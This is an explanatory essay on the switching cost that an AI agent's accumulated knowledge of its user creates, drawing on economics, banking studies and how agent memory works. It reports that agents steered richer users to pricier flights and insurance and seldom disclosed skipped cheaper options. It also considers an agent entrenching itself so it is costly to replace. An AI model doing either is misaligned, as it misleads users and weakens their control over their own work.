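# The knowledge an AI agent accumulates about its user as a switching cost

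## Switching costs, and what a long-serving AI agent knows

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as answering email or booking appointments, with little supervision. An agent that works for the same person for months or years learns how they like things done, whom they deal with, and what they have promised. Whoever takes over from the agent starts without most of that knowledge and has to rebuild it. Economists call this burden a switching cost, and since the 1980s they have worked out in detail how switching costs affect markets such as banking, software and air travel. They have given much less attention to the case in which the customer takes over the job.

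A freelance translator, for example, might have used an AI agent for three years to handle quotes, scheduling and client correspondence. The agent reads each enquiry, sets a price, finds time in the calendar and writes the covering note. Nothing has gone wrong, but the translator has decided to go back to setting prices personally.

The first enquiry comes from a law firm with a forty-page contract. The translator's standard rate is 14 cents a word, but the firm's last four invoices show 12, and the translator does not know why. The agent may have cut the rate in return for regular work, in which case 12 is still right, or to make up for one late delivery in March, in which case the firm should be back at 14 by now. A publisher writes next. Last autumn, in an email about something else, the agent promised the publisher ten percent off its next long book. The publisher remembers, but the translator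 never read the email. Both jobs need the same week, so a sensible price for each depends on whether the other can wait. One of the two clients has always tolerated late delivery, but the translator, who used to know this sort of thing about every client, now has to guess.

These are all small facts. A patient person could find some of them by searching the mailbox, but nobody ever wrote down others, such as how much lateness a client will tolerate.

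### Context and skill

In delegation terms, the translator is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a delegate decides or acts. An AI agent is a delegate, as is an office manager or a lawyer holding a power of attorney. The agent has context, which the translator now lacks. Context is what a delegate knows about one particular principal's preferences, relationships, commitments and past decisions. *AI Agents and Memory*, a think-tank brief from New America, explains that agents rely on stored memory to carry context from one session to the next.

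Context differs from skill. The translator can still judge what a translation is worth, a skill that applies to any client, and could quote a sensible price to a new one with patents to translate. Knowing about the publisher's ten percent helps only someone who deals with this publisher on the translator's behalf.

The two also call for different remedies. Someone who has lost a skill needs practice, but someone who lacks context needs information, and practice at pricing will not reveal a promise in an unread email. Better technology does not supply the missing context either. The newest agent on the market might negotiate far better than the one the translator has used since the beginning, but it could not explain the 12 cents. The old agent may hold the only record of why it cut the rate.

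### What counts as a switching cost

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, gives the standard, narrow definition: a consumer faces a switching cost when changing sellers means repeating an investment specific to the current one. The investment can be equipment, setting up a relationship, or the time spent learning a product. Everyday examples from *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) are moving a bank account, learning a second software package, and giving up nearly earned free trips from an airline's frequent-flyer programme.

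Large switching costs create lock-in. The first purchase in effect commits a buyer to a series of them, and the buyer stays with an option they would not choose if they were starting over. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute". People still switch when they get a good enough offer or have a bad enough experience.

Their survey reports several estimates of switching costs. Households that change breakfast cereals behave as if the change cost them $3.43 on average, which is more than the price of any of the brands. One estimate for Norwegian bank loans is about 4 percent of the loan. US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to return to their existing vendor, even after the analysis controlled for other reasons to prefer it. These estimates are rough because the studies assume that buyers don't consider the future. But they suggest that a switching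 cost can be substantial even where the buyer seems to have invested little, as with breakfast cereal.

In the translator's case the investment is context, and the agent made most of it by reading mail that the translator did not read. That may be why the switching cost is easy to overlook as it builds up. Farrell and Klemperer note that suppliers can also bear the expense of forming a relationship, and that in simple models the consumer pays the same total whichever side bears it.

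Their distinction between learning costs and transactional costs is also useful here, though context fits it badly. A customer who has moved from firm A to firm B doesn't incur a learning cost again by going back to A, because they now know how to use both. They do incur a transactional cost again, such as the cost of returning rented equipment. Context has to be learned, and the translator once knew every client, but clients change more than a word processor's menus do. They change staff, get used to a lower price and are promised new things, so the translator has to learn about them again to take back the work.

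### Procedural, financial and relational costs

Marketing researchers usually sort switching costs into three kinds. Procedural costs are the time, effort and uncertainty of finding a new provider and learning to use it. Financial costs include fees for breaking a contract and lost reward points. Relational costs come from breaking a personal tie to a company's staff or giving up a brand the customer identifies with.

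The translator's switching costs are mostly procedural. The translator would spend evenings reading three years of correspondence and get some quotes wrong along the way. There may also be a financial cost if the agent's subscription runs to the end of the year. The relational category fits awkwardly because it covers attachment to the provider. The translator may well have grown attached to the agent, but the relationships most at risk are with clients, who are not party to the subscription.

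*How Procedural, Financial and Relational Switching Costs Affect Customer Satisfaction, Repurchase Intentions*, a meta-analysis of 233 results from 153 articles and more than 133,000 customers, compares how strongly each kind of switching cost is tied to customers staying. Relational costs had the strongest correlation with an intention to buy again, at .41, against .30 for procedural and .26 for financial costs. The correlations with what customers actually did were lower for procedural and financial costs, at .14 and .11. The relational correlation was .43, but it deserves little weight because it rests on three results and 727 people.

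The same analysis found that satisfaction strongly predicted the intention to stay in industries with low procedural costs, with a coefficient of .68, but less strongly where those costs were high, with a coefficient of .53. The drop was larger for relational costs, from .72 to .51. When leaving is a nuisance, then, staying is weaker evidence that a customer is happy. These are correlations from ordinary consumer markets, and the underlying studies predate AI agents. Still, they are a reason not to treat the translator's three years of steady use as proof that the translator would choose the agent again today.

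### Keep, switch or take back

A principal who has delegated a decision can at any time keep the agent, make a provider switch, which moves the decision to another agent, or take the decision back and make it personally. The translator has chosen to take back only pricing, so the agent can go on scheduling jobs and writing to clients.

Standard theory compares keeping with switching. Farrell and Klemperer say in a footnote that they follow the economics literature in looking at switching costs between firms, and their simplest model leaves out taking back. In it, two identical firms sell to one buyer over two periods. Serving the buyer in the second period costs either firm c, and changing firms costs the buyer s. The rival will offer a price of c, so switching would cost the buyer c + s in total. The firm that made the first sale can therefore charge just under c + s and keep the customer.

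The model also requires the buyer's reservation price, the most they would pay before preferring to go without, to be higher than c + s. The buyer therefore never prefers to go without and only chooses between two sellers. That is a reasonable simplification for a loan or a box of cereal, since few people can make their own, but the translator could set prices without the agent. The value of the agent's pricing service to the translator depends on how well the translator could manage alone, and managing alone gets harder with every month away from the clients. So the reservation price, which the model holds fixed, would rise as the translator kept using the service, and even a seller with no competitors could benefit from that.

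Research on outsourcing has come closer to the translator's problem. Companies that hire outside firms to run their computer systems can also bring the work back in-house, which is called backsourcing. *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* examines whether switching costs affect the choice among those three options. Whitten, in an article on sourcing strategy, counts the costs of both changing vendors and backsourcing as switching costs, and writes that the client firm is increasingly "locked in" as they rise. The parallel is limited because a company that wants its systems back can hire people who have run such systems before, whereas no one on the job market has three years' experience of this translator's clients.

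Writing about AI memory has mostly returned to the two-seller picture. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) says that people who leave an AI system lose a tailored memory and have to teach the next one their preferences from scratch. It proposes, without testing the idea, that these switching costs will help concentrate the market, and that rights to carry one's data elsewhere would weaken the effect. *Beyond Provenance* (2026), a paper on the economics of personalised AI memory, also models portability, the ability to take stored context to another provider in usable form. In its model, portability matters more than legal title to the memory, but no one in the market provides portability. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), calls accumulated context the "glue" that keeps people with a chatbot, and focuses on what they can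 take to the next one.

All of that matters to someone changing agents, but it is less clear how it helps the translator, who has no new agent to load a file into. A new agent would know neither the translator's preferences nor the clients, whereas the translator knows the preferences but lacks the clients' recent history. The cost of switching providers is thus a poor guide to the reversal cost, which is everything a principal must spend or lose to take a decision back. The reversal cost could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the translator cannot read three years of email in an afternoon, as another agent might.

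### What the assistants of 2026 remember and do

The translator in the example is hypothetical, but companies already sell products that keep a memory across conversations and can act in a user's accounts.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT Work, the agent introduced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), acts across a user's apps and files and runs scheduled tasks while the user is away. OpenAI says a new Gmail message can trigger such a task, and Notebookcheck reports that the Gmail permission ChatGPT requests covers reading, composing and sending mail. The agent could therefore draft a quote by morning for an enquiry that arrives overnight.

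Anthropic's assistant Claude now uses one memory for both ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes context built up over months of conversation. In its example of an update for the user's manager, Cowork "already knows who that is and how she likes updates written". The memory is on by default for personal plans.

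Google's counterpart is Gemini Spark. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, it can use past chats and connected apps to answer email, move meetings and edit documents. Google still labels Spark experimental and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

OpenAI and Google both have the user approve certain actions, and Spark asks before it sends a message or buys anything. A translator who approved every quote would have seen the law firm's rate go from 14 cents to 12, but they might not remember the reason two years later, or might never have learned it. No one has used ChatGPT Work long enough to find out, because it has existed only since July 2026. Its earliest users will reach the translator's three years in the summer of 2029.

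## How the cost grows with use, and who profits from it

An agent that has worked with the translator for three years has a head start over any new agent. Economists have a model that measures such head starts. Its conclusion about who gains from them is fairly reassuring, but it depends on conditions that the market for AI agents may not meet.

### Learning from one user

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a product improves with use. In across-user learning, each person's use improves the product for everyone. Google Maps, for example, predicts traffic from the movements of all its drivers. In within-user learning, a person's past use improves the product for that person. A Nest thermostat learns when one household wants the heating on, which doesn't help the neighbours. The translator's agent is like the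 thermostat, since knowing about the publisher's ten percent doesn't help it serve other customers. According to Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021), within-user learning may create switching costs, but it does not create a network effect, where a product gains value because other people use it.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, compete for a user over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, both firms quote the user a price, and the user picks one of the two. Each product has a standalone value s, its worth to the user if the firm knew nothing about them. (In Farrell and Klemperer's model, s stood for a switching cost of a given size. Here the switching cost results from the learning.) After the user has used a product n times, it is worth an additional f(n) to them. The function f never falls, and it stops rising once the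 firm has nothing useful left to learn. A benefit next period counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

The entrant knows less about the user, so to win it must be better in some other way. Suppose the user has bought from the incumbent m times and from the entrant n times. If both firms learn at the same rate, the lead in standalone value that the entrant needs is

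Δ(m, n) = (1 − δ) × { [f(m) − f(n)] + δ[f(m+1) − f(n+1)] + δ²[f(m+2) − f(n+2)] + … }

The first bracket is the incumbent's advantage today. The second is its advantage next period if the user picks one firm now and stays with it, and so on for every later period. Multiplying by 1 − δ converts the discounted total into an equal amount per period. Hagiu and Wright prove that the entrant wins the user, now and in all later periods, if its lead is at least Δ. Otherwise the incumbent keeps the user permanently. Their full formula also allows the two firms to learn at different rates.

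For example, suppose learning adds 1 per period for up to 10 periods, δ is 0.9, and the entrant starts from zero. After five periods, the incumbent is worth 5 more to the user than an otherwise equally good entrant. If the user moved, the gap would stay at 5 for six periods because both firms would be learning at the same pace. It would then shrink by 1 per period until it closed, because the incumbent would have nothing left to learn. The discounted total of the gap is 28.2, equivalent to 2.8 in every period for ever.

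| Periods with the incumbent | Incumbent's extra value today | Lead the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.1 |

The switching cost therefore grows with use, but more slowly than the gap the user would notice between the old agent and a new one on the first day after switching. It stops growing when the agent stops learning about the user.

The lead the entrant needs depends heavily on the user's patience. After ten periods, it is 9.0 with δ at 0.5 but only 0.5 with δ at 0.99, because the time the new agent spends catching up hardly matters to someone who looks that far ahead. A translator who plans to retire next year is in much the same position as an impatient one, because a new agent would barely have caught up by then. If the entrant learned twice as fast as the incumbent did, up to the same limit, the lead it needs would fall from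 4.1 to 2.6.

Hagiu and Wright write that, to their knowledge, the switching-cost literature had not previously considered a cost that grows with the length of the relationship. A later version of their paper, *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), appeared in the RAND Journal of Economics. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) applies the idea to language models, describing "compounding switching costs" and asking how easily a company could leave a customised ChatGPT Enterprise for Anthropic's equivalent.

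### Why foresight loosens the tie

The table's second and third columns correspond to two kinds of user. If both agents were free, a short-sighted user would compare only what each is worth today, so after ten periods the entrant would have to be better by 10 to win this user. A far-sighted user knows that the entrant will also learn about them over time, and would switch if it were better by 4.1.

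When the firms charge for their agents, the same firm wins whether or not the user is far-sighted, because the entrant can make up for a lack of foresight with a temporary discount. But foresight changes what the user pays. Suppose two agents have equal standalone value, but the incumbent's has learned all it can about the user and the entrant's has learned nothing. Hagiu and Wright's profit formulas imply that the incumbent can charge a short-sighted user 10 above cost in every period, the whole value of what it has learned, but a far-sighted user only 4.1 above cost. The far-sighted user sees that each period spent with the entrant would make the entrant a stronger rival and improve every later offer, so the incumbent has to cut its price to compensate.

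Hagiu suspects that users are more short-sighted about products that learn than about ordinary networks, because the learning happens "under the hood". The translator hasn't read the agent's correspondence, and so has little idea how much the agent has learned about the clients, let alone how quickly another agent could learn the same things.

### When lock-in costs the user nothing

Even so, Hagiu and Wright's main result is benign. The firm that would create more value over the whole relationship wins the user, and it pays the user in advance for being locked in.

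In the same example, suppose both firms start from zero with equal standalone values, and the user is far-sighted. Each firm knows that today's winner can charge more later, so they bid the first price down to 5.9 below cost. The winner then raises its price by 1 per period, in step with its learning. The price passes cost in the seventh period and settles at 4.1 above cost in the eleventh. In present value, the early losses exactly cancel the later profits, so the winner earns nothing from the lock-in.

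The user is 5.9 per period better off than with a product that never learns. This gain is the same in the first period, when the agent knows nothing and is very cheap, as in the hundredth, when it knows everything and is expensive, because the price rises by the full value of every improvement in the agent's knowledge.

The bargain depends on strong assumptions. Both firms and the user know everything relevant, including how fast each agent learns and how often the user has bought from each firm. The user looks ahead, and each firm can quote each user a separate price. The losing firm stays in the market indefinitely, ready to bid, although it earns nothing. Hagiu and Wright can assume this because their firms have no fixed costs, whereas an AI company must spend a great deal on a model before it has any customers.

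Real assistants may learn from all their users as well as from each one. Hagiu and Wright show that when products learn in both ways, people have a reason to choose whichever one they expect others to choose, even when both competing products are free. The market can then settle on the worse product because everyone expects everyone else to use it.

### Low prices first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer's survey describes the usual price path in markets with switching costs as "bargains followed by ripoffs". In their simplest model, described in the previous section, the firm that made the first sale can charge almost c + s in the second period, where s is the switching cost. Competition for that first sale pushes the first-period price down to c − s, so the buyer pays 2c over the two periods, the same as if switching were free. This holds even if the buyer doesn't foresee the higher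 price, because two identical firms will charge the same later and offer the same discount now.

In practice the discount may never reach the buyer. Very low introductory prices can attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. Firms may instead spend their expected profits on advertising, which doesn't benefit the user. And the price can't easily go below zero. In the worked example, a short-sighted user would need a first price 58.6 below cost to be as well off as the far-sighted one. That discount is almost six times the most the agent's knowledge will ever be worth in a single period, and far larger than a free trial month.

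A firm with a public monthly fee also can't realistically charge each user a different price. If old and new customers pay the same, the firm has to balance exploiting old customers against attracting new ones. In a model by Beggs and Klemperer, which Farrell and Klemperer discuss, the price is lower when the market is growing faster. A low subscription price during a boom is therefore weak evidence of what the price will be when most potential users already have an agent. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs can push average prices either way but seem more likely to raise them.

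A supplier can also exploit its customers by letting quality slip. Farrell and Klemperer point out that fixing the price in advance does not solve this problem where a contract can't easily specify quality. For the translator, a drop in quality seems a more likely problem than a sudden price rise. The monthly fee is on every invoice, but the translator would struggle to notice if the provider moved routine quotes to a cheaper model that checked fewer old emails.

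The economist Oliver Williamson described the general pattern in 1985, in a passage that Farrell and Klemperer quote. In a "fundamental transformation", the winner of open bidding gains an advantage over its rivals in every later round because it controls assets specific to the transaction. For example, if a power station signs up one coal mine and builds its boilers around that mine's coal, the mine gains this advantage. With an AI agent, the specific asset is context, which the provider holds in usable form even though it came from the translator's own mail.

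### Banks that know their borrowers

Bank lending offers unusually good evidence on how suppliers use private knowledge of a customer, because credit registers record the terms of individual loans. A bank that has lent to a bakery for five years knows how the bakery behaves in a bad month, and other banks don't. In Sharpe's (1990) model, from *Asymmetric Information, Bank Lending, and Implicit Contracts*, banks use this knowledge to earn extra profit from long-standing customers. Because they expect that profit, they compete for new customers with loans that lose money at first.

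Suppose a fair loan rate is 4 percent for a reliable firm and 8 percent for a risky one, and only a firm's present bank can tell which it is. A rival offers 6 percent to everyone. The present bank keeps its reliable customers by charging them 5.9 percent and lets the risky ones go, so the rival gets only risky firms and loses money. The rival has to raise its rate, which lets the present bank charge reliable firms more too. Economists call the rival's problem the winner's curse, and the overcharging it allows informational hold-up. Cao, Garcia and Huylebroek (2024), in *Banking on deposit relationships*, trace the argument to Sharpe, to a 1992 paper by Raghuram Rajan and to later work by von Thadden.

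The classic evidence comes from loans to Bolivian firms between 1999 and 2003. In *Time for a change* (2010), Ioannidou and Ongena compared the loans that firms got from a new bank with similar new loans from the banks they already used. The new bank charged 0.89 percentage points less. It cut the rate by about another 0.36 points over the next year and a half, then raised it by more than 0.3 points a year. After three or four years, the firms were paying what they had paid before they switched. An earlier seminar abstract, *Time for a Change* (Ongena, 2007), adds that the new banks gave almost all their new customers the best credit rating. The old banks' ratings varied from firm to firm and largely determined the rates those banks offered.

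Later studies mostly find the same cycle, but its size varies widely. *Bank Lending in the Euro Area* (Di Filippo, Giordana and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than seven million loans made between 2021 and mid-2025. Firms that switched paid about 10 basis points less than similar existing customers of their new bank, when the average rate on loans to existing customers was 3.9 percent. On later loans the bank's margin rose by 4 basis points on average, with no significant rise in Spain or Portugal. The paper's literature review also lists a US study that found no discount. Hold-up appears to be real in many places, but in today's euro area it is small enough that a borrower might not notice it.

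Discounts for switchers could also be ordinary introductory offers that don't depend on private knowledge. Bank closures help separate the two explanations. Liaudinskas and Grigaite studied a Lithuanian bank that shut down after the regulator unexpectedly found that it had misreported its assets. Its most creditworthy borrowers saw their rates drop sharply to the market average once they had to borrow elsewhere. Before the closure, a firm that tried to leave looked as if the bank had turned it down, but afterward leaving was no longer a bad sign. Rates didn't change for clients of a healthy bank that closed at about the same time, so a new lender alone doesn't explain the drop.

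*Sorry, We're Closed* (Bonfim, Nogueira and Ongena, 2020) found that Portuguese firms that chose to switch banks got a discount of 63 basis points. Firms that had to move in a hurry because their branch had closed got no discount, even though their default rate was a percentage point lower. Customers who have to move quickly are apparently in a poor position to bargain. An AI agent's users might be in the same position if its provider shut it down at a month's notice.

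Hold-up can occur even within a single company. Gong, Ongena and colleagues (2025), in *Information frictions inside a bank*, found a similar cycle when Chinese firms moved between branches of the same bank. The discount deepened by 18 basis points over two quarters, disappeared within about a year, and then turned into a surcharge. According to the abstract of *Time for a Change of Scenery*, a study of branch switching at a large Chinese bank, new financial technology at first eased the hold-up and later made it worse.

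The analogy between banks and AI agents holds only in part. A bank privately knows whether a customer is worth having, so rivals hesitate to bid. A rival AI company has little reason to fear taking on a translator whom another provider was happy to lose, unless heavy users cost it more than they pay. The winner's curse should therefore be weaker for AI companies. But an AI provider, like a bank, has learned things about its customer and sets its price knowing that no competitor has learned them.

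### Managers who are costly to replace

So far the supplier has exploited a cost that arose in the normal course of business. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny describe managers who create the cost themselves. A chief executive can put a company's money into projects that would be worth less under anyone else. Replacing the executive then becomes expensive for shareholders, so the executive can ask for higher pay and more freedom over strategy. The projects need not be bad, but the executive chooses them partly because no one else could run them as well.

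The translator's agent might do something similar with prices. It could draw up a single rate card that anyone can read, or negotiate separately with each client, charging the law firm 12 cents and giving the publisher ten percent off. Each arrangement may be sensible and even bring in more money than the rate card would. But after three years, only the agent can keep track of them all.

An executive presumably does this on purpose, but an agent need not. If it negotiates each quote on its own merits and nobody counts the cost of a later handover, a tangle of special arrangements is likely. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* makes the related argument that a party with a far better memory of a shared history has power over the other, even if it is benevolent and never misuses what it remembers. The switching cost can therefore arise without intent, but to profit from it the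 provider must make a decision about price or quality.

Intent matters more for the remedy. If an agent sought to make itself indispensable, the translator would have to distrust its advice about whether to keep using it. If the dependence is a side effect, telling the agent to use a rate card wherever possible might prevent much of it. Providers more plausibly intend the dependence than agents do, since they earn more from customers who can't easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer judge that firms in general probably make their products incompatible with rivals' products too often.

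### Context that works against the user

Experiments suggest that an agent's knowledge of its user can sometimes harm the user, a possibility that Hagiu and Wright exclude by assuming that their function f never falls. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with access to a user's private information recommend more expensive things to people who seem rich.

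The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The lists covered flights from Denver to Chicago, monthly health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. Some agents got no personal information, some could look up the user's profile, and others could read the user's email. The researchers ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. They mainly measured the difference in average price between what an agent recommended to well-off users and what it recommended to users in financial trouble.

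Eight of the 13 models steered richer users to more expensive options in every category with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps between rich and poor users, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 and $122. Much of the gap came from higher prices for rich users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with access to private information raised the average flight price by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, the average price rose by $172 for rich users and fell by $14 for poor users.

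It isn't clear that this harms anyone. A rich traveller may prefer the better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prices, not whether users were better off. In the clearer test, the user asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, and the models seldom mentioned that they had passed over something cheaper. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, with gaps of $21 and $20. The most alarming result therefore depends largely on one model, and newer models have since succeeded all three.

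Hiding the financial part of the profile from the agent removed most of the gap, but hiding another part, such as the user's job, usually left the gap in place. In one case it widened the insurance gap by 40 percent.

These experiments bear only indirectly on an agent with years of context, because each was a single exchange with an agent that had no long-term memory. Priyanshu and colleagues varied how many emails the agents read as a stand-in for accumulated context, and they expect persistent memory to make the problem more serious. Their figures don't show a steady rise. With subject lines alone, no model had a significant gap. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 after two emails but $59 with the full inbox. The agents tended to open the financial emails first, and further reading seems to have diluted the impression those emails gave. A memory system that reduced three years of email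 to the note "wealthy" might bring back the larger gap, but these experiments didn't test that.

This also differs from hold-up, because no one in the experiments paid the models to recommend expensive flights, and the extra money would go to an airline or an insurer, not to the agent's provider. Changing providers would not help much, since models from different companies tended to steer the same users in the same direction. Naming a maximum price helped more, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed one.

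## What the agent knows, and how much of it can be written down

Hagiu and Wright's model represents everything an agent has learned about its user as a single number. Anyone who takes over from the agent needs to know what kinds of knowledge that number covers, because some are much easier to pass on in a short note than others. For example, a promise fits in one line, but pages of notes might not convey when to hold firm on a price and when to give way.

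### Four kinds of context

The translator's agent has learned her preferences, for example that she would rather lose a rush job than work on a Sunday. It also knows about other people, such as which client tolerates late delivery. It has made commitments, including the publisher's ten percent discount. And it knows, or once knew, the reasons for past decisions, such as why the law firm pays 12 cents.

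Sometimes others have this knowledge too. The translator already knows about Sundays. The publisher remembers its discount, and the email about it is still in the sent folder. The patient client knows how much lateness it will tolerate, though it has good reason not to tell a supplier. The law firm may have its own idea of why it pays 12 cents, but only the agent knew the actual reason.

With most software, only the user knows the reasons for what they do. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that online platforms record what people do but not why. Google can record a search for a laptop, but only the person searching knows whether the laptop is for work or a gift. When a user delegates work to an agent, the agent knows reasons that the user does not, as with the law firm's rate.

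### Why some knowledge is costly to pass on

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face but usually can't say how they do it. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that it guides what people do although they haven't put it into words. An experienced office manager may sense from the tone of an email that a client is about to complain, but be unable to say which words gave it away.

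The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1992) focused more on how hard knowledge is to pass on, calling it general if it is easy to pass on and specific if it is hard. *The Value of Specific Knowledge* (Schwab, 2023) gives medical examples. A patient's blood pressure is general knowledge because a doctor can write it down. Whether the patient will take a pill every day, and how best to talk to them about it, is specific knowledge. Context can be of either type. The publisher's discount concerns only one client, but it is as easy to pass on as a blood pressure reading.

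In Jensen and Meckling's account, an organisation can bring knowledge to the person who decides, or give the decision to the person who has the knowledge. The translator's agent, by contrast, took over pricing when it knew nothing about the clients, and acquired the specific knowledge by doing the job. That knowledge is now a reason to leave pricing with the agent.

Schwab also measured the effect of losing a doctor when the records stay in place. The US military sometimes sends its family doctors overseas with combat units, for reasons unrelated to how well they treat patients. Their patients generally stay with the same clinic, and the next doctor has the same electronic file. Patients who lost their doctor still went on to use 3 to 5 percent more physician services. Many healthy patients saw no change, but use rose by 20 percent or more among those who most needed someone to coordinate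 their care. The file seems to have been enough for simple cases but not for complicated ones, though some of the increase may reflect lost trust, which Schwab could not separate from lost knowledge.

In 1994, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel defined the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra expense of getting it to a particular recipient in a form that the recipient can use. The same information can therefore be sticky for one recipient and not for another. Three years of client correspondence, for instance, is stickier for the translator than for a second AI agent.

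Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray (2000) thought that economists were calling too much knowledge tacit. They argued that people could write much of it down but haven't, because the benefit doesn't yet justify the cost. The reason for the law firm's rate fits this description. The agent could have recorded it in a sentence on the day it cut the rate, but nobody expected to need it. Since an AI agent can write notes with almost no effort, their argument implies that it could write down much more of what it knows than a human assistant does. But it is hard to know in advance which details a successor will need.

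### How an agent's memory works

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets during training. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* distinguishes these from external memory, such as logs, user profiles and searchable databases. The weights are usually the same for every customer, so what an assistant knows about one translator is mostly in external memory. Before each reply, software collects text from that memory and gives it to the model with the new request.

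The simplest such text is a standing instruction, for example never to quote below 11 cents. The user writes it once, and the software includes it every time.

Saved notes come from a step called extraction, in which a model reads a finished conversation and picks out what to keep, based on its instructions. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, instructs the model to keep stated preferences, stable background facts, the user's limits and well-grounded traits, and to leave out passing moods, one-off tasks, and facts about third parties that reveal nothing about the user. The model must also be able to support every note with a direct quotation from the user.

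Under those rules, the agent would remember that the translator dislikes Sunday work, if the translator had mentioned it. It would lose most of the rest, including a client's patience with late delivery, which is a fact about a third party, and the discount the agent offered the publisher, which the user never mentioned. A company selling a business agent would presumably write different rules, but any memory that focuses on the user is likely to miss much of what the agent learns about everyone else.

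Users seldom choose what goes into the notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 percent of them without the user asking. About 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user.

A large store won't fit into every request, so the software retrieves only part of it. It converts each note or message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new request, and fetches the entries whose numbers are most similar. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, each of which gave the model material from its ten best matches, up to 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The most similar entries aren't always the most relevant. An enquiry about a forty-page contract resembles other messages about contracts, but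 it doesn't much resemble an apology for a late delivery in March, which might be the reason for the client's rate.

A fourth system in the same tests summarises instead. When the model's input reaches about 20,000 tokens, the system condenses the oldest exchanges into a file until the input falls below 10,000. The model reads the whole file before every reply, so it can't miss a note through a bad search, but it can still lose whatever the summary left out.

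An agent can also look things up in connected accounts. New America compares the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other services, to a USB-C plug. To book a doctor's appointment, an agent could get the user's preferred time from a calendar, their usual transport from a navigation app and their insurer from a health app. More sources can improve predictions, though perhaps only slightly. When Wang and colleagues had 15 people give an agent their Google activity as well as their Amazon history, the agent's five best guesses included a real future purchase in 90.0 percent of cases, up from 86.6 percent. But the user then no longer has one place to check everything the agent knows.

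### What the user can read

Users of the main assistants can generally open and edit their saved notes and standing instructions, and the translator can search the mailbox. Only the company that runs the model can read other parts of an agent's working record. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), an essay by the AI tools company Earendil, calls these parts "provider-sealed state".

A model's reasoning is the text it generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic can return this text to the customer's software in encrypted form, but only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic also offers a readable summary written by another model. When a model searches the web through the provider's search tool, the customer sees citations and perhaps a list of links, but not the full text that the model read. Some services also encrypt their summaries of long sessions. An application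 may store only a reference number for a conversation whose contents are on the provider's servers.

Those contents may not stay there for long. According to Earendil, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers keeps responses for at least 30 days by default, except for items in a stored conversation. A similar Google interface keeps them for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. If the translator's agent ran on such a service, the invoice would still show 12 cents and the sent folder would still hold the offer, but the reasoning that led from one late delivery to a lower rate might survive only as unreadable text, or not at all.

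Sealing has some justification, because it lets a customer continue a session without the provider storing the reasoning in between, which helps companies with strict privacy rules. Earendil also has an interest in open records, since its own tools work better with them. It describes developers' interfaces, which differ from the memory settings in a consumer app. A readable trace also wouldn't necessarily show the true reason. New America cites research suggesting that such traces may become harder to monitor as developers train models for results.

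### Whether text can be tacit

People can't write down how they recognise a face, which is Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge. An agent's external memory is mostly text, though, and anyone who has access to it can print all of it. It may seem to follow that nothing the agent knows is tacit, even if the translator has a lot to read.

That is right about the stored facts, but a decision also depends on how the agent weighs them, which the notes may not record. Suppose the agent has three notes: the law firm sends work every month, the publisher gets ten percent off its next long book, and the translator dislikes working on Sundays. Both clients want the same week. The agent gives it to the law firm and offers the publisher the week after. The notes don't specify how much a regular client's goodwill is worth compared with one large book. The agent made that judgment itself, and the translator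 can find out how only by looking at its choices in this case and others like it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes how a system builds a picture of its user by extracting facts from what the user wrote and then inferring broader traits from those facts. If the system records both, the user can inspect them. The model later weighs the facts and traits to make a decision, and how it does this depends on its parameters as well as on what was recorded.

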